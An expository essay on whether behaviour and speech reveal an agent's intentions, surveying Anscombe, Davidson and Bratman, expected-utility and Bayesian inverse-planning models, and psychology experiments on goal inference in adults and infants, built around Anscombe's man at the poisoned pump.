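# Whether behaviour and language reveal an agent's intentions, and whether utility functions over histories can encode them

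## What an intention is

An intention is a commitment to an action or an aim. A woman who intends to visit her brother on Sunday has settled on going, which is more than wanting to go and different from expecting to go. People constantly infer one another's intentions from what they do and say, and courts punish people according to the intentions they find. Philosophers of action study what an intention is and how it relates to the act. Decision theorists study how an agent's choices depend on its preferences and beliefs, and they usually represent the preferences as numbers. Comparing the two fields raises the questions of how much an observer can learn about an agent's intentions and whether such numbers can record them.

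### The man at the pump

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagined a man working a hand pump to fill the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. The party chiefs who live in the house with their families control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that the deaths of the people in the house would bring good men to power, and he has told the man at the pump about the poison and this calculation.

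In Anscombe's example, a man is moving his arm, pumping water, filling the cistern and poisoning the household. He is also contracting certain muscles, casting a shadow on a rockery and making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm. Anscombe took all of these to describe a single action, while philosophers who count actions more finely would say that he performs several at once. Either way, the problem is to say which of these things he does intentionally.

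Anscombe's test was to ask the man why he was doing something. If asked why he is poisoning those people, he may say that he wants good men in power. If asked why he is tapping out that rhythm, he will probably say that he didn't realise he was. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay with extracts from the book, uses replies like these to class the poisoning as intentional and the tapping as not. An action is therefore intentional only under some descriptions. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father. So "Did he do it intentionally?" has no answer until someone says what "it" is, and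 a film of the scene would not supply that description.

Some descriptions of the pumping form a series. The man moves his arm in order to pump, pumps in order to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern in order to poison the household. Each later description gives an intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe. He also produces the shadow and the clicking, but they are not part of the series.

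A different man could pump the same poisoned water without having joined the plot. He knows about the poison, but when someone challenges him he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. This labourer and the plotter know the same facts, make the same movements and cause the same deaths, but the plotter pumps intending to kill the people in the house, while the labourer pumps intending to earn his pay.

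The two men also illustrate three ways in which people speak of intention. The evening before, each man already intended to pump the next day, which is intention for the future. In the morning, each pumps intentionally. Each also has an intention with which he pumps, and these intentions differ. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has three meanings. Speaks (2004) remarks in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* that "intention" is not much like "bank", whose meanings are unrelated. A good account therefore has to explain how the three uses are related, and philosophers judge the rival accounts largely by how well they do so.

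### Three accounts

Conradie (2014), in a thesis that assesses the field, names the theories of Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman as the three most influential.

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. People ask "Why?" for several purposes, and Speaks distinguishes a request for evidence ("They're serving french fries." "Why do you think so?"), a request for a cause ("Why did the lights go out?") and a request for someone's reason ("Why did he walk out of the lecture?"). Only the last bears on intention. An agent can reject this question by saying that he didn't know he was doing the thing. The question also doesn't apply when the answer gives a mere cause, as when a man knocks a cup off the table because a face at the window made him jump. It does apply when the agent answers "For no particular reason", so he has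 still acted intentionally.

The same question applies to statements about the future. "I am going to fail this exam" may be a prediction, which the speaker would support with evidence, such as having failed all the others. It may also express an intention, which she would support with a reason, such as wanting to annoy her parents. On this account, an act can be intentional without anything extra happening inside the agent at the time, and an inquiry into what someone intends should start with what they do. Anscombe also claimed that agents know what they are doing without having to observe it.

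Speaks objects that we may learn of intentions through actions even though intentions are something else, lying behind the actions. Physicists likewise learn about electrons from the blips they cause on an instrument, and nobody concludes that electrons depend on blips. Some of Anscombe's successors hold instead that intending to do something already amounts to having begun it, however feebly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists cases that this view has trouble explaining. A person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which takes no preparation. A person can also intend to walk home by the shortest route but take a wrong turning. It is then hard to say what makes the walk an attempt at the shortest route, unless it is an intention that exists apart from the walking.

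Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints two papers that give different accounts of intention, and he says in the introduction that the earlier account was wrong. According to that earlier paper, published in 1963, anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing fancy) and believes that his action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair a primary reason and argued that it causes the action. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler, which are four descriptions of one action. The man's wish to turn on the light explains his flipping the switch but not his alerting the prowler.

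Davidson holds that the reason for which someone acts must cause the action, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the labourer at the pump loathes the party chiefs. He then has two reasons to pump, to earn his wages and to kill the chiefs. If he really is only doing his job, then for Davidson only the first reason causes him to pump. To say that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother is to redescribe his going to church in terms of the reason for it, so the account needs no separate item called "the intention".

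But a reason can cause an act in the wrong way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how a reason must cause an act for the act to be intentional.

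A different problem changed Davidson's mind. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never buy a board or drive a nail. There is then no action that mentioning the intention could redescribe, so the intention, at least in this case, has to be a state of the person. It would be odd if such states vanished when the work began. A writer forming the first letter of the word "action" seems to have the same attitude to the rest of the word as just before the pen moved. In his 1978 paper "Intending", Davidson therefore took intention for the future as the basic notion, reversing his earlier order of explanation.

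Davidson, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described an intention as "an all-out, unconditional judgement that the action is desirable". A desire presents an action as good in some respect, whereas an intention is a judgement without that qualification, and the agent's beliefs must also allow for the action to happen. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads this account as giving up the attempt to reduce intention to anything else. Intending differs from simply wanting, because people want many things that they have no intention of doing. It also differs from believing that one will act, because the grounds are different. In an example from Speaks (2009), *Davidson on pure intending*, my reason for intending to get up early is that I have a seminar to prepare, and my reason for believing that I will is that I trust my alarm clock.

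Bratman objected that people can choose between options when they think neither is better, as a hungry donkey should between two identical bales of hay. If intending to take the left bale means judging it more desirable, nobody who sees that the bales are equal can intend to take it. Weakening the judgement to "no less desirable than the other" allows a person to intend to take the left bale, but it also allows her to intend to take both when she knows she can take only one. Weakness of will is another problem, since a smoker may conclude that she ought to quit and still light another cigarette. Davidson replied by distinguishing a verdict on all the considerations the smoker has in view from the unconditional judgement on which she acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have accepted this reply.

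Bratman's own account, in his 1987 book, starts from the role intentions play in planning. Suppose that on Monday the labourer forms the intention to pump on Friday. He will tend not to reconsider every morning, although news of a flood might make him. He will work out how to do it, and if he believes he needs a key to get into the yard, he is irrational unless he tries to get one or gives up the plan. He will turn down a job on the coast for the same day. Even a very strong desire to pump on Friday would not commit him to any of this, since he could also want to be on the coast without being irrational. Intentions in this sense let people decide in advance for moments when they cannot think well, and coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

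Bratman defended the habit of sticking to plans by its long-run benefits, but critics ask why the benefits of a general habit should move someone on an occasion when dropping the plan would be better. His account also explains less about small spontaneous acts, such as waving to a friend across the street, which people do intentionally without any identifiable plan. Still, it is probably the most useful of the three for inferring intentions from the outside, because it lists things that an intention should lead an agent to do. An observer using Anscombe's account has to rely on the agent's answers, and one using Davidson's has to infer a cause that they cannot see.

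### Results that an agent intends and results that an agent foresees

The labourer expects the people in the house to die, and he may be as sure of it as the plotter is. But their deaths are a foreseen side effect of what he does, meaning a result he expects but is not trying to bring about.

Anscombe offered a way to tell the two apart. A man cannot claim to do one thing in order that another should happen and also accept that it won't happen if he does. If someone tells the plotter that the poison has lost its strength, and he believes it, he can no longer be pumping in order to kill. The labourer can accept the same news and pump on, since his aim never depended on the poison. Bratman's account points to a further difference. If the poison is settling at the bottom of the tank, the plotter has a problem to solve, perhaps by stirring the water, and the labourer has none. (Bratman himself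 drew the contrast with two bomber pilots.)

An agent intends the means he chooses, even those he regrets. The plotter may not want anyone to die and may care only about good government afterwards, but he intends the deaths because they are part of how his plan achieves this. Anscombe relied on this point in "Mr Truman's Degree", a pamphlet against Oxford's award of an honorary degree to the American president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She wrote that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. She held that it is not murder to attack munitions factories and dockyards as carefully as one can, even when it is statistically certain that some innocent people will die. But she added that unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns such an attack into murder, so the distinction was not meant to excuse indifference.

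Philosophers disagree about whether the labourer poisons the household *intentionally*. By Anscombe's criterion he does not, since "I didn't care about that" is not one of the answers that mark an act as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he does, because he goes on pumping after he learns of the poison, although he does not intend to poison them. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "intentionally". Both sides agree that he does not intend to kill these people, and neither has to say that he is blameless.

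This is open to abuse, because any plotter can claim he was thinking only of his wages. Anscombe saw this and asked whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are.

### Choice in numbers

Decision theorists would describe the man at the pump without the word "intention". They would assign each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more he prefers that outcome, and a probability given each option he might take. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that option. In the standard theory, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

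Suppose the labourer assigns a utility of 10 to getting paid and −2 to working for nothing, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the foreman will pay. The expected utility of pumping is (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −2) = 8.8. If going home has a utility of 3, he pumps. Suppose the plotter assigns 10 to the death of the party chiefs and −2 to their survival, thinks there is a 90% chance that the poison will work, and also assigns 3 to going home. His expected utility of pumping is also 8.8, so he pumps too. The only difference is which outcomes the 10 and −2 are assigned to, and nobody can see that by watching the handle move.

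A single choice is only a small part of an agent's policy, which is a rule that gives its action, or the odds of each action, after any sequence of actions and observations it might have had so far. "Pump while the foreman watches, rest when he leaves" is part of a policy. The plotter and the labourer act alike this morning, but their policies probably differ somewhere, for instance in what each does after learning that the poison has lost its strength. Decision theorists can likewise assign a utility to each complete sequence of actions and observations, called a history, as well as to an outcome such as a paid wage.

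### Missing evidence and missing facts

A neighbour looking over the wall sees the man's arm going up and down. This fits both the hypothesis that he is a plotter and the hypothesis that he is earning his pay. When the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis, it underdetermines which is true. Underdetermination is always relative to some body of evidence, and more evidence may resolve it. The neighbour could ask the man what he is doing, or offer him his wages to stop and see whether he does.

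Indeterminacy is a stronger condition, in which no fact settles which hypothesis is right. Suppose the man at the pump likes both the money and the thought of the chiefs dying, and has never had reason to separate the two. Perhaps nothing in his thoughts, his brain or what he would do in other circumstances makes one of them his aim in pumping. If so, the neighbour could not decide between the hypotheses even with a complete record of his life and nervous system.

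It is easy to move from the claim that no evidence could show which of two intentions an agent has to the claim that there is no fact about which it has. Whether this inference is valid depends on what an intention is. If intentions consist entirely in patterns of conduct and speech, and all possible conduct and speech fits both intentions equally well, then there is no fact about which one the agent has. On Davidson's causal view this does not follow, because one of the man's two reasons may have caused him to pump even if no observer could ever tell which.

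This raises two questions. The first is how far an observer can work out an agent's intentions from its actions and words, and whether there is still a fact about what it intends when that evidence doesn't settle the matter. The second is whether a utility function over histories, which assigns a number to every complete sequence of an agent's actions and observations, can encode an intention and so distinguish the plotter from the labourer.

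## Inferring intentions from what people do

A neighbour watching a man work a pump can predict much of what he will do without knowing anything about his nerves and muscles. If he is a labourer, he will probably slow down when the foreman leaves and go home once he is paid. The philosopher Daniel Dennett examined predictions like these in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and called the method behind them the intentional stance. Psychologists have since reversed the method to model how people infer someone's goals from their actions.

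### The intentional stance

An observer who takes the intentional stance towards something first decides to treat it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and what it has been able to perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. She then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. The labourer has seen the foreman leave, so he believes nobody is checking on him. He wants his wages and would rather not tire himself out. The neighbour therefore expects him to take a rest.

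Dennett contrasted this with two other ways of predicting. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup, as when she works out where a ball will land. From the design stance, she relies on what the thing is for and assumes it is working. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle use any of the three, but calculating the currents in its circuits would take far too long, and so might tracing its program. It is easier to look for the best move and expect the computer to play it.

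The easier methods of prediction are also riskier. A mercury thermometer heated to 500 °C no longer measures temperature, so anyone who predicts its behaviour from its design will be wrong. Predictions that assume a person is rational can likewise fail if the person is drunk or confused. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that many people have irrational beliefs and desires, and that the intentional stance offers no guidance about them.

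In *True Believers*, Dennett also set out two opposing views of what makes it true that someone has a belief. Realists compare having a belief to having a virus, an objective fact about a person's insides that outsiders can often make good guesses about. Interpretationists compare it to having style or talent, because whether someone has it depends partly on the interests of whoever is asking.

Dennett thought that the patterns in human behaviour are objective, but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can see them. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, he compares a Martian, who predicts human affairs by charting physical paths, with an Earthling, who predicts them from beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would look like a marvel to anyone without the intentional stance, because they would miss patterns that persist through a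 great deal of physical variation. For example, a man who intends to be home for dinner will take another road if the first is closed. Dennett also allowed that two rival interpretations might fit these patterns equally well.

### Reasoning backwards from actions

Dennett's method starts with beliefs and desires and ends with a predicted action, whereas the neighbour sees the action and wants to know what lies behind it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people solve this problem by running a model of rational planning in reverse. For each goal that the agent might have, the observer asks how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had it. She combines this with how probable the goal was to begin with, using Bayes' rule:

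P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the observed actions. The right-hand side is the likelihood of the actions under that goal multiplied by the prior probability of the goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer works out the right-hand side for every goal and rescales the results to add up to 1.

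The likelihood has to come from some account of how agents choose. A perfectly rational agent would never take a worse option, so one slip would be enough to rule out the goal that the agent really had. Modellers therefore usually assume that agents are noisily rational, which means that they take better options more often but not always. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses this formula:

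P(a | b, g) = exp(−β Q(g, b, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(g, b, a′))

Here *a* is an action, *g* is the agent's goal and *b* is the state the agent believes it is in. Q(g, b, a) is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching the goal after taking that action. The sum runs over all available actions, and the minus sign makes actions with a higher Q less likely. The number β controls how reliably the agent picks the action with the lowest Q. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a mistake. Allowing for mistakes partly answers Stich's objection, but these mistakes are random, and many human failings, such as procrastination, are not.

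The same formula works with expected utilities, with a plus sign in the exponent because higher utility is better. The labourer's expected utility is 8.8 for pumping and 3 for going home. With β = 0.5, his probability of pumping is exp(4.4) / (exp(4.4) + exp(1.5)), or about 0.95. The plotter's utilities are the same, so his probability of pumping is also about 0.95.

Suppose the neighbour thinks that one man in a hundred at such a pump is a poisoner and that the others are there for their wages. She looks over the wall and sees the man pumping. The probability that he is a poisoner is now:

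(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.01

This is exactly where she started. She could watch him pump on paid days for a year and the figure would stay the same.

Then he turns up on a public holiday, when nobody will pay him. A poisoner would still pump with a probability of 0.95, since he isn't there for the money. A wage earner would be giving up a day off for nothing, so suppose that his probability of pumping is only 0.05. The neighbour's calculation becomes:

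(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The probability of poison is now 16 times higher, but the man is still more likely to be a wage earner, because wage earners were so much more common to begin with. A neighbour who treated the two goals as equally common would put the probability of poison at 0.95.

If the man came on a second unpaid holiday, the figure would rise from 0.16 to about 0.78, provided the two days were independent evidence. They may not be. If nobody has told him that holidays are unpaid, he will come on both days expecting his wages. The model in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* allows for this by inferring an agent's beliefs and goals together, but the neighbour then also needs a view about what labourers are likely to believe.

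The ratio between the two likelihoods, which was 1 on the paid days and 19 on the holiday, determined how much the neighbour's estimate changed. Behaviour is evidence about goals only when different goals would lead to different behaviour. A plotter who knows this can hide the plot by doing only what a labourer would do.

The result also depends on which goals the neighbour considers. Her calculation leaves out the possibility that the man pumps on holidays for the exercise, and including it would have lowered the probability of poison. Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals could explain any behaviour, and later proofs show that choices alone do not reveal an agent's goals. An observer discounts strange goals largely by giving them a low prior probability.

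### Aliens in mazes

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this kind of calculation. They told 16 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that they would watch members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a goal. In each of 99 clips, a dot moved across a grid, past a wall, towards one of three places marked A, B and C. The clip paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was.

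In some clips the wall was solid, so the shortest routes to A and B were the same until the dot had passed it. Participants rated A and B as similarly likely up to that point. In other clips the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall anyway, its movements were the same as before, but participants rated B as less likely because an alien heading for B could have taken the shortcut.

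Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. In the first, each alien had a single fixed goal. In the second, the goal could change along the way, and in the third, the alien might stop somewhere before its final goal. The fourth was a simple rule that the alien is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole journey and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from somewhere new. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements.

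| Model | Goal, judged during the journey | Goal, judged afterwards | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule came within 0.01 of the best model. Most of the clips are therefore weak evidence that people reason about plans, because someone who noticed only the dot's direction would give much the same answers. The evidence for such reasoning comes mainly from clips in which the latest move fitted both A and B but the earlier path did not fit both. Participants who had seen the dot go around the wall instead of through the gap thought A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the two were about equally likely under the simple rule.

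The model with changing goals fitted the first experiment best when it assumed that goals changed fairly rarely. This resembles Bratman's claim that intentions tend to persist but can give way to new information. But to fit the second experiment, the model had to assume much more frequent changes. Baker and colleagues suggest that asking people about earlier goals may have encouraged them to think that the goals had changed.

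The third experiment shows how observers decide whether a detour is intentional. A person who strays slightly from the shortest way home may just be wandering, but someone who passes through the same distant street from several starting points probably has business there. Participants reasoned the same way about the aliens, inferring a stop when the dot repeatedly went out of its way to cross the same square. The inference was stronger for larger detours. Participants did not infer a stop when a wall forced the dot through that square.

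These correlations measure how closely people agree with a model, not how often they are right. If a dot had moved for a reason that neither the participants nor the model considered, both would have been wrong. Baker and colleagues also told the participants that the dots were intentional agents and marked the possible goals on the screen, which is help that the neighbour at the wall does not have.

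### The options that people turn down

In ordinary life, observers have to work out for themselves what else an agent could have done. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, studied how people do this, using short stories about pairs of people. In one story, two people at a food truck take bites from the same burrito. They could have walked away, or fetched a knife and divided the burrito. What an observer can infer from the shared bites depends on how hard it would have been to get the knife and on how well the two people know each other.

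In Chen and colleagues' model, the cost of an action is physical effort plus social discomfort. The discomfort is risk × (1 − I)^γ, where risk is how far the action exposes the two people to each other, I is how intimate their relationship is, and γ sets how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort. If biting from the same burrito has a risk of 0.8 and γ is 1, the discomfort is 0.72 for near-strangers (I = 0.1) and 0.08 for a couple (I = 0.9). A language model reads the story, proposes other things the pair could have done, and rates each option for effort, risk and how well it would satisfy them. A separate probabilistic model then uses those ratings to infer what the pair wanted.

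Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants. People who read that two near-strangers had shared a burrito concluded that the pair really wanted it, but concluded this less strongly about close friends. They took a refusal to share as stronger evidence of not wanting the food when the two were close. When participants had to infer the relationship instead, sharing suggested intimacy, but less so if the pair were very hungry or the knife was far away, because either fact could also explain the sharing.

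In Study 1, which was about desire, the full model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.991, against a ceiling of 0.997, which is roughly how well one half of the participants predicted the other half. A version without social discomfort produced almost the same inference about desire whatever the relationship. The correlations are so high partly because averaging across many stories smooths out individual disagreements. The model also treats each pair as a single planner, so it cannot represent someone who shares reluctantly because the other person insists. This matters for intention because two people can do something together with quite different aims.

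The same reasoning applies to the man at the pump. If the neighbour learns that the foreman sacks anyone who stays at home on a holiday, she has a good explanation for the unpaid pumping that doesn't involve poison. The likelihood of that pumping under the wage-earner hypothesis rises from 0.05 towards 0.95, and her suspicion falls back towards 0.01.

An observer also needs to know what the agent's body can do and how objects behave. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, showed 60 people the first move someone made on a pile of blocks, and asked which of two finished arrangements the builder was aiming for. In other trials, people saw the starting and finished arrangements and chose the builder's first move. An observer who doesn't think about gravity can easily miss some goals, because pulling out one block can be an efficient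 way to make the others drop into place without touching them.

Shah and colleagues' model simulates the arms, the blocks and gravity, and assigns lower probabilities to plans that take more energy. Its predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.88. It did better than distance-based rules, a robot-planning model that lacked gravity, and ChatGPT 5.0, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken. People also took longer to answer when the model gave the two options closer probabilities (r = −0.54). This supports the idea that people weigh possible plans, although the experimenters had again limited the choice to two options.

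### What infants understand

People start inferring goals from actions well before they can talk about intentions. Six-month-old infants expect someone who has been reaching for an object to keep pursuing it, according to research that Baker and colleagues review. Between 6 and 12 months, infants can infer an agent's goal, action or surroundings if they know the other two, even when the agent is only a shape on a screen.

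In *Understanding the intentions of others*, Andrew Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-olds would copy what an adult did or what he was trying to do. For instance, an adult tried to pull apart a toy dumbbell, but his hands slipped off the end. The infants then got the object. Across five objects, infants who had seen only failed attempts completed about four of the intended acts, as did those who had seen the adult succeed. Infants in the control groups completed about one. Meltzoff also built a mechanical device whose pincers slipped off the dumbbell in a similar way. Infants who had watched a person fail were about six times as likely to pull the dumbbell apart as those who had watched the device.

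These infants inferred a result that they had never seen. The control groups had the same toys and the same opportunity to handle them, so handling alone is unlikely to explain how the infants knew what the toys could do. It is harder to rule out that the failed attempts just drew their attention to the ends of the dumbbell. The machine was meant to address this, but infants may also find a machine less interesting to imitate.

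In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) asked whether infants consider what else an adult could have done. Infants aged 14 months watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this while holding a blanket around herself with both hands, and others saw her do it with the blanket in place and her hands free on the table. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands used their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants thought she used her head because her hands were busy, but when her hands were free, they assumed that using the head mattered.

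Other results challenge this explanation. Paulus and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation in infancy*, argued that infants copy the action when it matches something their own bodies can do. Infants have to lean on the table with both hands to lower their heads, and a woman whose hands rest on the table looks like she is doing the same. Beisert and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants*, thought the blanket distracted the infants, and they reversed the pattern by changing how eye-catching the surroundings were. The original study had only 27 infants, so it is weak evidence against these results.

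This disagreement is part of a wider one about how infants understand actions. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* distinguishes accounts on which infants draw on their own experience of moving from accounts on which they rely on cues, such as an object that starts moving by itself or reaches the same end by different routes. Both could be right, for different actions. Infants clearly track goals, but it is less clear that they do so by working out what a rational agent would have done.

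### Reading the movement itself

The calculations so far treat "pumping" as a single act, the same for the plotter and the labourer. An observer who watched closely might see the two men move differently. People often begin to prepare their next movement during the current one, so someone who will pour from a bottle may pick it up differently from someone who will drink from it. *Sensorimotor Coarticulation in the Execution and Recognition of Intentional Actions* describes a model that uses this overlap. It compares the hand movements it observes with those it would generate for each of several immediate or more distant goals.

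Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, filmed people reaching for a bottle either to pour or to drink. Observers who saw only the reach and grasp could tell the two apart to some extent, and they did better on the reaches whose measurable features, such as hand shape, differed most between pouring and drinking. But Naish and colleagues (2013), in *To eat or not to eat?*, found that observers failed to detect differences that instruments had recorded in the hands and muscles of people reaching with different goals. Movements can carry information about what someone will do next, but observers use it only sometimes.

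The philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod (2005), in *The motor theory of social cognition*, argued that movements reveal only a limited amount about intentions. They imagined Dr Jekyll as a surgeon who removes appendixes from anaesthetised patients to cure them, and Mr Hyde as a man who makes exactly the same scalpel movements on victims who are awake, to cause them pain. An observer who could reproduce the hand movements perfectly in their own motor system would still not know which man they were watching.

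The grasping experiments don't refute this. Pouring and drinking require different movements a moment later, so people have a reason to grasp differently in preparation. But Jekyll and Hyde need the same incision, just as the plotter and the labourer both need the cistern to fill. A guilty man might grip the handle more tightly, but that would be a sign of nerves. A labourer with a sick child at home might be nervous too, and a calmer plotter would not grip it that way.

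People seem to adjust for this limit. In the four experiments of *What Are They Up To?*, participants learned which intentions were common, then identified intentions from films that showed more or less of a movement. They used both the movement and their expectations, but relied more on their expectations when identifying the overall goal of a series of actions than when identifying the goal of a single movement. This is sensible, but it means judgements about further aims depend most on what the observer already believed.

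### Where observers go wrong

An observer can also see an intention where there is none. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944), in *An experimental study of apparent behavior*, showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box with a door. They asked the students to describe what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people who chased, fought and hid. Baker and colleagues note that adults interpret such films this way even when experimenters tell them not to. The students presumably knew that triangles don't have aims, but they could not easily describe the motion without treating it as action.

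Evelyn Rosset (2008) argued in *It's no accident* that adults assume by default that actions are intentional and must make an effort to think otherwise. She gave people sentences such as "He broke the vase", which could describe an accident or a deliberate act. They chose the deliberate reading more often when they had to answer quickly. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) disputed the general claim, reporting that people were no more likely to infer an intention than an accident. If the bias exists, a hurried observer will set the prior for intention too high, and the error will matter most when the behaviour is ambiguous.

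Foreseen side effects raise a different kind of problem. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) told people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who heard this story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said that he helped the environment intentionally.

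The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, and the labourer has that attitude to the poison. Knobe's result therefore suggests that most people would say the labourer poisons the household intentionally, which conflicts with Anscombe's criterion. If the pump were unexpectedly delivering medicine, they would probably not say that he helps the household intentionally.

Knobe thinks moral judgement is a normal part of how people decide whether an act is intentional, in which case their answers aren't mistaken. Others think blame distorts people's judgement of intention, because those who are angry with the chairman look for grounds to hold him responsible. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested in 2004 that people avoid saying the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally because it would sound like excusing him.

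Edouard Machery (2008) offered an explanation that doesn't depend on morality. People may count a side effect as intentional when the agent accepts it as a drawback of getting what he wants. In his example, a man wants a large drink and doesn't care that it comes in a commemorative cup or, in another version, that it costs a dollar extra. People were much more willing to say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally than that he got the cup intentionally, though there is nothing wrong with paying a dollar. Likewise, people may call the harm to the environment intentional, but not the help, because only the harm looks like a drawback.

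Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo (2010) connected the effect to how much behaviour reveals about a person. Most people will do something that helps the environment if it also makes money, so people learn little about the chairman when he does it. Going ahead despite a norm against causing harm is less common and therefore more informative, much like pumping on an unpaid day. This fits the Bayesian account well, but people learn from the harmful choice only that the chairman cares little about the environment, not that he was trying to damage it. A jury that moves from "he did it intentionally" to "that was his aim" would be mistaken.

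## What statements of intention add

If the neighbour cannot tell from the pumping whether the man is a plotter or a labourer, she could ask him. His answer might tell her more than a year of watching him pump on paid days. But he might lie or be wrong about himself, so how much weight she should give his answer depends on how people know their own intentions and how often they misreport them.

### Why "I am going to take a walk" is not a forecast

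"I am going to take a walk" has the same grammatical form as "It is going to rain", and either can turn out to be true or false. Anscombe used "prediction" broadly enough to cover both sentences, and orders as well. When a doctor tells a patient that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre, the sentence can express the doctor's decision, instruct the nurse and inform the patient. As in the exam example, "I am going to take a walk" expresses an intention if the speaker would support it with a reason for walking rather than evidence that the walk will happen.

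People can also intend one thing while expecting the opposite. A prisoner may be as certain as possible that he will break down under torture and still be determined not to. He could say "I'm not going to talk" to express his intention and "I'm going to talk" to express his belief about what will happen.

Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists will match. But suppose the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine. He can't correct his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective has written "butter", though, the detective should make exactly that change. Anscombe calls the shopper's mistake one of performance and the detective's one of judgement. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the modern name for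 this contrast, a difference in "direction of fit".

A shopping list can be at fault if it includes something the shopper can't get. Anscombe imagined shopping in Oxford with "tackle for catching sharks" on her list. If she came home without it, the mistake would be in the list rather than in what she did. Similarly, a man who says he is going for a walk, without realising that his door is locked, is mistaken about what he can do.

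If a man says he is going to take a walk and then stays at home, a neighbour can't conclude that he misreported his intention. The man may have lied, or he may have meant it and failed to go.

### Knowing without looking

The shopper knows what he is doing without watching himself, while the detective has to watch him to find out. Anscombe called the shopper's kind of knowledge "knowledge without observation". Someone writing on a blackboard likewise knows what he is writing without looking at it, and people know the position of their own limbs in the same way.

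Anscombe also held that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that they are doing it. In an example from *Acting as a Reason*, a person dials a number by sitting on their phone. They aren't dialling intentionally, even after they hear the ringing and realise what has happened. On this view, intentional action requires knowledge that does not come from noticing what one is doing.

This would explain first-person authority, the special weight people give to a speaker's account of her own intentions. Anscombe thought people tend to exaggerate this authority. An onlooker can usually name some of a stranger's intentions just by describing what the stranger is doing, although intentions can seem like something only their owner could report, because he can form one and change his mind before acting on it. The man at the pump also can't make it true that he is only doing his job by saying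 so. If he put the poison in the water himself, or keeps pumping after the foreman tells him to stop, the neighbour has good reason not to believe him. His statement matters most when everything he does is consistent both with only doing his job and with intending to poison people.

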